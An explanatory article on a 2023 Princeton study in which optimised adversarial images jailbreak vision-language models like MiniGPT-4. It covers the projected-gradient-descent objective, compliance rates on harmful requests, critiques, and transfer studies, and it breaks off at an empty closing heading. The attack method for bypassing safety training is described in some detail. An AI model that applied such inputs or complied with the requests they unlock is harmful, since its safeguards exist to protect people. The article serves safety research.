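# Visual adversarial examples that jailbreak aligned language models: the 2023 Princeton study

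## The question the study asked and how the attack works

In June 2023, researchers at Princeton University reported that a single image, altered by an optimisation procedure, could make a safety-trained AI model comply with many kinds of harmful requests that it would otherwise tend to refuse. They had optimised the image only to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, but it also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests on quite different subjects.

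In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to a language model's safety training once its developers add vision. They gave two reasons to expect trouble. First, images are continuous and high-dimensional, and a decade of research had found such inputs very hard to defend. Second, an attack could do more damage than one on an image classifier, which makes the classifier return a wrong label. A language model under attack can produce almost any text, and developers were already starting to connect such models to robots and other software.

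### Vision-language models and their safety training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. An encoder turns each image into vectors of the same kind, and the language model processes them as it does the vectors for text.

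MiniGPT-4, the main model in the study, joins an existing image encoder to Vicuna, an openly available chatbot model, through a single linear layer (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *MiniGPT-4*). Vicuna receives each picture as 32 vectors. The developers trained only the linear layer, leaving the encoder and Vicuna unchanged. They trained it for about ten hours on four processors, using some five million pairs of images and captions, then much more briefly on about 3,500 detailed image descriptions. Training on captions and descriptions does not teach a model to refuse requests, so whatever caution MiniGPT-4 has comes from Vicuna, whose own safety training consisted of text.

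Developers call that training alignment. A newly trained language model only continues text in the manner of its training data. That data includes a good deal of toxic material and, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, few examples of an instruction followed by an answer. Instruction tuning supplies such examples by training the model further on instructions paired with the desired responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Vicuna had only instruction tuning, on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT, and it also acquired ChatGPT's habit of declining harmful requests.

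In this literature, "aligned" means only that training has made a model helpful and inclined to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. In early 2023, people wrote most jailbreak prompts by hand, typically using a pretext or role-play.

### What adversarial examples do to image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered by optimisation to make a model misbehave. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a classifier mislabel pictures by computing barely perceptible changes that maximised its error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, an effect called transferability. An attacker can use this effect by computing the change on one network, called the surrogate model, and then trying it on another.

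In the standard example of an adversarial image, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) altered a photograph of a panda. They shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on their network's numerical scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The network had classified the original correctly, but it labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

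Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear unit, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each value changes only slightly, but the total change grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), so shifting each by 1/255 changes the sum by about 590m. Random noise of the same size changes it much less because its effects tend to cancel. Deep networks are not linear, and this explanation is one of several. The question is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to it.

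### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. In theirs, Qi and colleagues mainly assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them. This is realistic for MiniGPT-4, since anyone can download it. An attacker without the weights has only black-box access and would have to optimise the image on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target model. The researchers tried this approach too.

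The conversation lasts one turn. The attacker supplies the adversarial image, $x_{adv}$, followed by a harmful text request, $x_{harm}$, so the model receives the pair $[x_{adv}, x_{harm}]$. The attacker wants the image to be universal, meaning that it works with any harmful request to the same model, including requests the attacker didn't have in mind when making it. Someone with no technical skill could then reuse the image.

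The attacker here is the model's own user, so the picture does not have to fool a person. Concealment matters more when a third party plants malicious material in something an honest user passes to the model, such as an email, which Carlini and colleagues treat as a separate case.

Safety training is imperfect, and models sometimes comply with harmful requests even when the accompanying image is harmless. A fair test therefore needs a benign-image baseline, the rate of harmful output with an ordinary image. The attack's effect is the increase over that rate.

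### The objective

The attacker looks for the image that solves

$$x_{adv} := \arg\min_{\hat{x}_{adv} \in B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x}_{adv})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{adv}$ is a candidate image, and $B$ is the set of images the attacker will consider. The $y_i$ are the $m = 66$ sentences of a small corpus. They are derogatory remarks about one gender, one race and the human race; the paper does not name the gender or the race. The term $p(y_i \mid \hat{x}_{adv})$ is the probability that the model generates sentence $y_i$ when given the candidate image. It is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each conditional on the image and the tokens before it.

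The negative logarithm turns a probability near 1 into a number near 0, and a tiny probability into a large number. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The sentence has probability $10^{-20}$ and contributes about 46 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If a change to the image raises each token's probability to 0.5, the contribution falls to about 14. $\sum$ adds up the contributions of all 66 sentences, and $\arg\min$ selects the image with the smallest total, called the loss.

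The harmful requests that the researchers later put to the model do not appear in this expression. During optimisation the model receives an image but no request, and the only text involved is the corpus. The researchers report being surprised that the image did more than make the model repeat those 66 sentences or others like them. One of their examples is a request for help with a murder, a subject they had never optimised for.

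### How the optimisation runs

Qi and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the image, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established for testing classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

PGD repeats a short cycle. The attacker runs the model on the current image and computes the loss, then uses backpropagation, as developers do in training, to compute the gradient. The gradient shows which direction to change each of the image's 150,528 values to lower the loss. The attacker moves every value a small fixed amount in that direction. If a value is now too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted value, a step called projection. The Princeton attack ran for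 5,000 steps, lowering the loss to make the chosen sentences more likely, whereas Mądry and colleagues raised the loss to increase a classifier's error.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may differ from the original, as a fraction of the full range from 0 to 255. At ε = 16/255, a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 104 to 136. If a step would move it to 138, the projection returns it to 136. A value of 5 may end anywhere from 0 to 21, since 0 is the lowest possible value. The budget applies to each value separately, so every pixel may change by the full amount at once.

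The researchers made two kinds of images. Constrained images start from a photograph of a panda and limit how much it can change, so that at the tightest limit the result still looks like the panda. Unconstrained images start from random noise, and their pixels can take any valid value. An unconstrained image works well enough for an attacker who is also the user. Constrained images are relevant to a different concern, that a picture that looks harmless to a person or a moderator could have the same effect.

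### The analogy with prompt tuning

Qi and colleagues took the idea that 66 sentences about three groups could loosen a model's behaviour in general from prompt tuning, a way of adapting a language model to a task using few resources. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) left them frozen. They instead learned a "soft prompt", a few vectors placed before the user's text and adjusted by backpropagation until the model performed the task well. For models with billions of parameters, this matched the results of tuning all the weights. The advantage of soft prompts, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), is that they turn a discrete search for the best wording into a continuous problem.

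An image given to a VLM plays much the same role as a soft prompt, the term Zhu and colleagues use for the vectors their linear layer passes to Vicuna. On this view, the attacker is doing prompt tuning with a malicious task. The 66 sentences serve as a few examples of how a model without safety training might write. The image adapts the model to that "jailbroken mode", and the model generalises from the examples as it would with any other task.

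The comparison with prompt tuning fits the procedure, though an image is more restricted than a true soft prompt. Prompt tuning sets the vectors directly, while an attacker who works with pixels can reach only vectors that the encoder and the linear layer can produce from some picture. Qi and colleagues say that the idea inspired and motivated the attack, but they do not demonstrate that it explains the breadth of the effect. Their evaluation measures what the model writes, which does not establish that anything inside the model corresponds to a mode.

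In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) later recorded the internal vectors of three VLMs as they handled openly harmful requests with pictures attached. The vectors for refusals and for compliance formed separate clusters. The researchers drew a line from the average refusal vector to the average compliance vector and measured how far adding an image moved the model's internal state along it. The movement was larger when the model complied, and close to zero for innocent inputs. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model still registers the request as harmful but has moved into a distinct state in which it does not refuse.

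That is compatible with the idea of a jailbroken mode. But most of their pictures were generated illustrations or images of harmful keywords, and the one gradient-based attack they included was not the Princeton one, so we can't infer from these results how the 2023 image works.

### Why images are easier to search than text

In principle, the attack could use text instead of an image, since text could fill the same 32 positions in MiniGPT-4's input and the same loss would apply. In a footnote, Qi and colleagues compare how many inputs each option allows. Each of the 150,528 values in an image has 256 settings, which makes $256^{150,528}$, or about $10^{362,507}$, possible images. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10,000^{32} = 10^{128}$ possible forms. Even the tight budget of 16/255, which leaves at most 33 settings per value, still allows up to about $10^{228,579}$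 images.

These figures are correct, but they explain little on their own. Many of those images differ by amounts that hardly affect the 32 vectors. Even $10^{128}$ candidates are far too many to search exhaustively, so an attacker in either space needs a method that leads almost directly to a good one.

For an image, a single backward pass computes a gradient that gives a useful direction for all 150,528 values. Because pixel values lie close together, the attacker can take a small step in that direction and expect the loss to fall. The starting point doesn't seem to matter much either. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly. They used small classifiers, so the finding applies to VLMs only by analogy.

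Text can't be changed in small steps because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between one word and the next. A gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of swapping a word, so the attacker must run the model to check it.

Carlini and colleagues showed how serious this difficulty is. They built test problems on GPT-2, an older language model. For each problem, brute force had already found a text that produced the required output. The better of two leading text optimisers solved 11.1% of them. Even with ten times as many tokens, which raises the number of candidate texts to the tenth power, it solved only 30.6%.

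Better use of gradients made more difference. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared text optimisers by how often they made Vicuna output specified harmful strings. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, succeeded in 25% of cases, and their own method, a close relative, succeeded in 88%. Qi and colleagues had used AutoPrompt's algorithm for the text attack they compared with their images, so the advantage they measured for images is partly due to the weakness of text optimisers in early 2023.

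### Versions of the paper and its neighbours

Xiangyu Qi, Kaixuan Huang, Ashwinee Panda, Mengdi Wang and Prateek Mittal reported experiments on MiniGPT-4 alone in the June 2023 version, which they presented as a talk at a workshop on adversarial machine learning at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A revision in August added Peter Henderson as an author and two more models: InstructBLIP, based on Vicuna like MiniGPT-4, and a version of LLaVA based on LLaMA-2-Chat, whose developers had used RLHF as well as instruction tuning. The final paper appeared in the 2024 proceedings of the AAAI conference, in the track on safe, robust and responsible AI, and lists all six authors at Princeton.

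Two other groups reported related results that summer. One of them, Carlini and colleagues, also in June, used optimised images to make MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and a third VLM produce chosen toxic phrases in every trial. Existing text attacks did much worse, and the best succeeded only 8% of the time against Vicuna. The group's objective was narrower than the Princeton study's. They optimised each image to make the model begin its reply with a specific harmful phrase, and counted a success when the phrase appeared. This is strong evidence that an image can control a VLM's output, but it doesn't show whether one image can work for many requests, which is the question the Princeton study adds most to.

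Carlini and colleagues also conjectured that a stronger optimiser would break text-only models in the same way. Zou and colleagues confirmed this in July. They found strings of text that made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful test requests when added to the prompt. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access. Success rates reached up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

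Zou and colleagues made their text strings universal by optimising each one over many harmful requests at once, so that the model would begin its reply to each request by agreeing. The Princeton image was optimised without any requests, so it is harder to explain why it works on so many. The text result also shows that Vicuna's vulnerability does not come only from vision. Without an image encoder, the model would have avoided the easier attack, but a sufficiently good search over words could still defeat its safety training.

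## What the experiments measured

Qi and colleagues attacked three openly available vision-language models. Most of their evidence comes from MiniGPT-4. They added InstructBLIP to test the attack on a second model built on the same language model as MiniGPT-4, and LLaVA to test it on a model with stronger safety training.

### The three models

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both contain the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, though InstructBLIP uses a slightly later release. InstructBLIP passes the image vectors and the user's text to Vicuna without the chatbot format that MiniGPT-4 adds. Vicuna's weights are unchanged in both models, so both inherit the cautious behavior it learned from ChatGPT conversations.

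The LLaVA model contains LLaMA-2-Chat, also with 13 billion parameters. The developers of LLaMA-2-Chat used instruction tuning and then repeated rounds of RLHF, with data from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Qi and colleagues considered LLaMA-2-Chat the most strongly aligned open model of the time and the closest in its training to commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude. LLaVA's usual training also changes the language model, but they kept it frozen while adding vision so that it would keep its alignment.

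### Forty requests, scored by hand

To test whether the image makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, the researchers wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories: attacks on identity groups, disinformation, violence and crime, and hostility towards humanity as a whole, which the paper labels X-risk. MiniGPT-4 picks each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. The researchers therefore collected ten replies to each request with each image. They read the replies themselves and counted a reply as a success if it contained the harmful content requested.

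| Input alongside the request | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial image, unconstrained | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
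| Optimised text instead of an image | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Every adversarial image raised the rate of harmful responses in every category. The unconstrained image produced the highest rates for identity attacks (78.5%) and disinformation (91.1%). The image whose perturbation was limited to 32/255 produced the highest rates for violence and crime (87.3%) and hostility to humanity (73.3%).

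Even with an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4 complied about half the time with requests for disinformation and for help with violence or crime. The attack therefore accounts for 42 points of the 91.1% compliance rate.

The change was sharper for two requests that the researchers sampled 100 times each. One asked for a hateful speech against humanity and the other for help in getting away with murder. With an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4 refused each at least 70% of the time. With the adversarial image at 16/255, it complied with the first in 83% of replies and with the second in 78%. Both are showcase examples from the paper's opening figure, so the averages over 40 requests are a better guide.

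The paper does not say how many requests belong to each category. The percentages fit 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, which add up to 40, although one percentage is given as 50.1% and half of 150 replies would be 50.0%. If this inference is right, the last column comes from 30 replies to three requests, and the rise from 20.0% to 73.3% is from 6 replies to 22.

By the same inference, MiniGPT-4 complied in about 40% of replies with an ordinary image, then 67%, 78% and 79% as the budget ε grew, and 82% with the unconstrained image. A larger ε generally raised compliance, with most of the gain reached by 32/255, but it did not help in every category. The rate for hostility to humanity fell by 20 percentage points between 32/255 and 64/255, a difference of six replies that could easily be due to chance. Compliance also need not rise steadily with ε. A larger budget lets the attacker reach a lower loss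 on the 66 sentences, but the image with the lowest loss may not produce the most compliance with other requests.

Some of the categories are close to what the researchers optimised for. Their corpus has 21 sentences about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity, so increases in identity attacks and hostility to humanity are to be expected. The increases of 42 points for disinformation and 37 for violence and crime are better evidence of a general effect. The identity attacks also targeted groups missing from the corpus, including Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with disabilities.

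The adversarial image did not make the model hostile in response to every request. In the preprint *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) report that MiniGPT-4, even with the strongest image, wrote a friendly tweet when asked to congratulate a friend on a thesis defence. This is the only such example they give.

Scoring by hand involves judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that it has no accepted standard, but an independent re-run gave similar results. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports running the Princeton team's code against MiniGPT-4 and scoring five replies to each of the same 40 requests, counting only harmful replies that were relevant and useful. The team behind the re-run was promoting a rival attack, so it had little reason to exaggerate the original attack's success.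 The attack raised the rate of harmful replies from 30.8% to 81.5% for identity attacks, from 53.3% to 82.2% for disinformation, from 57.3% to 85.3% for violence and crime, and from 33.3% to 60.0% for hostility to humanity. These percentages are consistent with the same split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests across the four categories.

### Toxic continuations on all three models

A larger, automated test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Qi and colleagues gave the model each of the 1,225 prompts in its "challenging" subset with an image, then scored the continuations with two classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify. Each classifier scores a text from 0 to 1 on six attributes, such as threat or identity attack, and the researchers counted a text as toxic if any score passed 0.5. They ran the test three times and averaged the results.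 The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations according to Perspective.

| Image | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA (LLaMA-2-Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 61.3% | 30.3% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 60.2% | 52.3% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 51.5% |
| Unconstrained | 66.0% | 55.7% | 50.6% |

LLaVA started at about a quarter of the rate of the other two models, as expected from its stronger safety training. At the tightest budget, its rate was still below the other two models' rates with an ordinary image. But at 32/255 it rose by 43 points, the largest rise on any of the three models, to more than five times its baseline. On InstructBLIP, the tightest budget had the highest average, but the three runs varied by several points, so the order of the four images means little.

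The images increased some kinds of toxicity more than others. On MiniGPT-4, the share of continuations that Perspective classed as identity attacks rose from 2.7% to as much as 17.4%, in line with the subject of the corpus. Profanity roughly doubled, from 25.1% to 49.6%, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 16.9%.

### A thousand more requests, and why the measures disagree

Qi and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4, but not the other models, on a larger set of direct requests than their own 40. They ranked a collection of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations by harmfulness and used the opening messages of the 1,000 most harmful. They then assessed the replies with three automatic raters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of replies with an ordinary image and 24.7% with the adversarial image at 32/255, the most effective of the four. The share flagged by a classifier called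 ToxiGen rose from 7.8% to 26.1%. The third rater was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, a type of model used in RLHF to predict human preferences. The share of replies it scored very low rose from 36.3% to 56.5%.

The researchers note that some of the flagged replies contained material absent from the corpus, such as instructions for self-harm and sexual content. Both remained rare, with self-harm instructions rising from none to 0.8% of replies and sexual content from 1.8% to 2.8%. Most of the increase was in harassment (5.1% to 17.5%), violence (8.2% to 17.0%) and hate (2.4% to 10.7%).

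With an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4's rate of harmful output was about 40% by the human evaluation, 34.8% on RealToxicityPrompts and 9.4% by OpenAI's tool. Different prompts account for some of the spread, but the evaluations also measured different things. A person reading a reply can see whether the model did what the request asked. Perspective and Detoxify detect hostile or obscene language, so they may pass a calm explanation of how to commit a crime but give a high score to abuse that ignores the request. OpenAI's tool covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content, but not disinformation or fraud. A reward model may give a low score to a reply that is poor but harmless.

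The raters differed widely even on identical replies, with rates of 24.7%, 26.1% and 56.5% for the same image. Qi and colleagues note that such tools miss a good deal of harmful content and that ToxiGen is less likely to flag long texts. They describe their whole evaluation as a proof of concept. Comparing rates from different tests makes little sense. The increases over the baseline within each test are more informative, and on these models every adversarial image produced an increase, whichever rater did the scoring.

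### The comparison with a text attack

The researchers also tested whether images are easier to optimise than text. They replaced MiniGPT-4's 32 image vectors with 32 text tokens and minimised the same loss on the same 66 sentences, again for 5,000 steps. The text could be anything, including gibberish. The search took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still ended with a higher loss than even the tightly constrained image.

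The text was also weaker as a jailbreak. It substantially raised the rates for identity attacks and disinformation, and it raised the disinformation rate more than the image at 16/255 did. It made little difference to hostility towards humanity, and it cut compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50.1% to 24.0%. If the split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 is right, overall compliance rose only from about 40% to 46%.

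On RealToxicityPrompts, however, the same text produced 54.8% toxic continuations, slightly more than the 53.6% for the image at 16/255. That image had raised compliance with the 40 requests to 67%. An input can therefore make toxic text much more common without greatly increasing compliance with requests. The choice of 66 sentences also can't fully explain why the images work on so many requests, since the text attack used the same sentences.

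Qi and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee that images are easier to attack through than text, and they wrote that better text optimisers might narrow the gap. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks* includes a test of the stronger optimiser from Zou and colleagues on MiniGPT-4, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set compiled by Zou's group. By hand scoring, the model complied with 37% of the requests without an attack, 50% with the optimised text and 64% with the Princeton image. It complied with 83% when given an image optimised, like the text, to make it begin by agreeing. These results favour images, although the text was only 20 tokens long and an image fills 32 positions.

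### Obeying requests or continuing toxic text

The researchers call their image universal. The strongest challenge to that description comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), who argue in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* that images of this kind mostly amplify toxicity already in the text.

The study's argument starts from the loss used to optimise the image, in which each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. After the first few words of a derogatory sentence, the model is already producing abusive text, and the image only has to make it continue. The optimisation doesn't require the image to turn a refusal into an answer.

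Kim and colleagues first measured how often toxic text alone, without any attack, leads a model to produce harmful text. They gave the model an ordinary image, started its reply with a fragment of text, and let it finish the reply. On InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a later LLaVA model, harmful continuations rose from almost none for the fragments with the lowest toxicity scores to about 20% for those with the highest.

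Kim and colleagues then optimised images on the Princeton corpus and tested them with several sets of prompts. By their count, 71.4% of the prompts they used from RealToxicityPrompts are explicitly toxic, compared with 1.5% of those in AdvBench, which request harmful things in ordinary language. On InstructBLIP, an optimised image raised the share of outputs that Perspective classed as toxic from 29.4% to 51.6% on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 1.2% to 4.8% on AdvBench. They conclude that such images work poorly when the prompt contains no openly toxic language.

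Kim and colleagues' own results weaken that conclusion for InstructBLIP. Perspective measures offensive language, and a model can comply politely with a politely worded harmful request. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each reply from 1 to 10 for how clearly it violated a safety policy, and counted only the 10s. By that measure, the same image raised InstructBLIP's rate on AdvBench from 14.3% to 48.3%, a bigger increase than on RealToxicityPrompts (24.0% to 43.6%). LLaVA-1.5 fits the criticism better, since its rate rose only from 9.2% to 15.9% on AdvBench but from 27.9% to 53.4% on RealToxicityPrompts.

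The results of the human evaluation on MiniGPT-4 are also hard to explain as toxic continuation alone. Requests for disinformation or help with a crime are instructions, and the people scoring the replies checked whether each reply contained the harmful content requested. The increases in both categories were still large in the re-run, which used a stricter standard.

The criticism identifies a real weakness, which the re-run also found. On the 100 AdvBench requests, the image raised the compliance rate by 27 percentage points, compared with about 35 on the Princeton team's own 40 requests. More than a third of the replies to the AdvBench requests still failed to give a useful harmful answer. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks* attributes this to highly toxic replies that don't follow the request. In one example, the model responded to a request for a computer virus with a tirade against humans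 as careless carriers of a deadly virus.

On MiniGPT-4, the image can fairly be called "universal" in the sense that it increases compliance with many kinds of request, including kinds unrelated to the corpus, though the model does not then obey every request. The evidence is thinner for LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat, the only one of the three models with RLHF. Qi and colleagues tested it only on RealToxicityPrompts, where they showed that an image can make it continue hostile text. They did not measure whether the image makes it carry out harmful instructions.

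## Whether the result holds on other models

In the results so far, the researchers tested each image on the same model they had optimised it on. An attacker could try to jailbreak a different model by showing it an existing image or, with access to its weights, by optimising a new image on it. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. For example, the optimisation may work on every model an attacker runs it on, yet produce images that each work only on the model used to make them.

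### Transfer among the three original models

Qi and colleagues optimised images on each of their three models and tested them on the other two. They measured the effect only with RealToxicityPrompts, so "transfer" means that the second model wrote more toxic continuations, as scored by Perspective. They did not test whether a transferred image makes a model obey harmful requests. Their main table gives the result for the strongest of four images in each pairing.

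| Image optimised on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Every attack in this table raised toxicity, and Qi and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. But choosing the best of four results after seeing them all makes the attack look more effective, and the full results, in an appendix, are more mixed.

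| Optimised on → tested on | No attack | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
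| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |

When images made for one of the two Vicuna-based models were tested on the other, all eight raised toxicity, though one did so by less than the variation between runs. Of the 16 results that involve LLaVA, only six show a clear increase, three are less than 1.5 points above the rate with no attack, and seven are below it.

An attacker could not have used performance on the surrogate model to pick the image that would work best on the target. The unconstrained image from MiniGPT-4 raised that model's rate to 66.0% but lowered LLaVA's to 6.5%. An attacker able to query the target could try all four images.

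The transferred effect was also less specific. Images made on LLaVA raised the share of its outputs containing identity attacks, the main subject of the training sentences, from zero to as much as 10.2%. Images made on the other two models never raised that share above 0.6%, and most of the toxicity they added was profanity.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use the same image encoder and the same language model, Vicuna, while LLaVA differs from them in both. Three models are too few to tell which shared part helped the images transfer.

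### A test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues examined this question on a much larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, which was released in July 2024 and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They used more than 40 open VLMs, most of them from Prismatic, a suite of models that differ in their image encoders, language models and training data. They also built 18 new VLMs on more recent language models.

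Their objective differed from the Princeton study's. They gave the model harmful requests together with the image, and optimised the image to make useful harmful answers more likely, using hundreds or thousands of request-answer pairs, depending on the dataset. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, then judged whether replies to new requests were both harmful and helpful to someone with bad intentions. Abusive text that ignored the request therefore did not count as a successful jailbreak.

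The researchers attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model they had optimised it on, usually in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had had safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or a language model with the attacked model. Changing the starting image or the training text made no difference.

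Optimising against several models at once had improved transfer in earlier work on classifiers and on text jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took three different groups of eight VLMs and optimised one image against all the models in each group. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one.

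They found partial transfer only between models that were nearly identical. In one experiment, four models started with the same encoder, language model and initial values in the connector, the small network that passes image vectors to the language model. All four were trained on the same data, but three also had additional data. An image optimised on the model without the additional data raised the rate of replies that were both harmful and helpful on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

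Further training reduced or eliminated the effect. The researchers optimised an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes through the data, the rate was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. The image did not transfer at all between two models that began identically when one had an extra stage of training for its connector alone.

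Attacking eight close relatives of a target together produced nearly as much harmful output from the target as attacking it directly, except when the target was the model with the extra training stage. An attacker is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a commercial model to work with. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out transfer attacks on VLMs. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they suggest that a different optimisation might have changed the result.

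They classify the Princeton result as partial transfer because it showed more toxicity on other models but did not show full jailbreaking. The two studies used different measures, which may explain much of the apparent conflict between them. A transferred image, like the Princeton team's text attack, could make toxic text more common without greatly increasing compliance with harmful requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute a 2024 report by Niu and colleagues that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke other open VLMs. Niu's group counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with a listed refusal phrase, and did not report success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer's group gave the same LLaVA model one of the published example requests with no image, it produced almost the same harmful answer.

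### Why an image might work on only one model

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that the optimiser can exploit the peculiarities of eight models at once without finding a weakness that a ninth shares. That would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one. They also suspect that the connector hinders transfer, because the extra stage of connector training was enough to prevent it.

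Some of the same researchers developed a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal vectors. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but the second network's internal vectors are a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. Adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vectors changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ holds the weights that turn those vectors into an output, and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the rotation.

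If the attacker chooses the best $\delta$ for the first network and the rotation is random, the average size of the effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. For 5,000 dimensions, that is about 1%, and the effect is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images act on VLMs in this second way. Words are common to all the models, but each language model receives an image as vectors from its own encoder and connector. To test the idea, they optimised soft prompts on one language model and tried them on others that use vectors of the same length, where they mostly failed. Strings of text optimised on two Prismatic VLMs did transfer, with success rates from 0 to 100% on 14 others. Images also transferred, but only between VLMs whose image vectors were already closely aligned.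 These results support the comparison between adversarial images and soft prompts that inspired the Princeton attack, and suggest that this resemblance also limits how well images transfer between models.

All VLMs take pixels as input, and altered images can transfer very widely between them when the goal is something other than jailbreaking. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene, and succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average across ten leading commercial models. Those images change what a model reports seeing but do not make it obey harmful requests. One possible reason for the difference is that developers everywhere train image encoders to recognise the same things, but nothing in that training makes the same vectors weaken refusals in different models.

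### Running the method afresh on newer models

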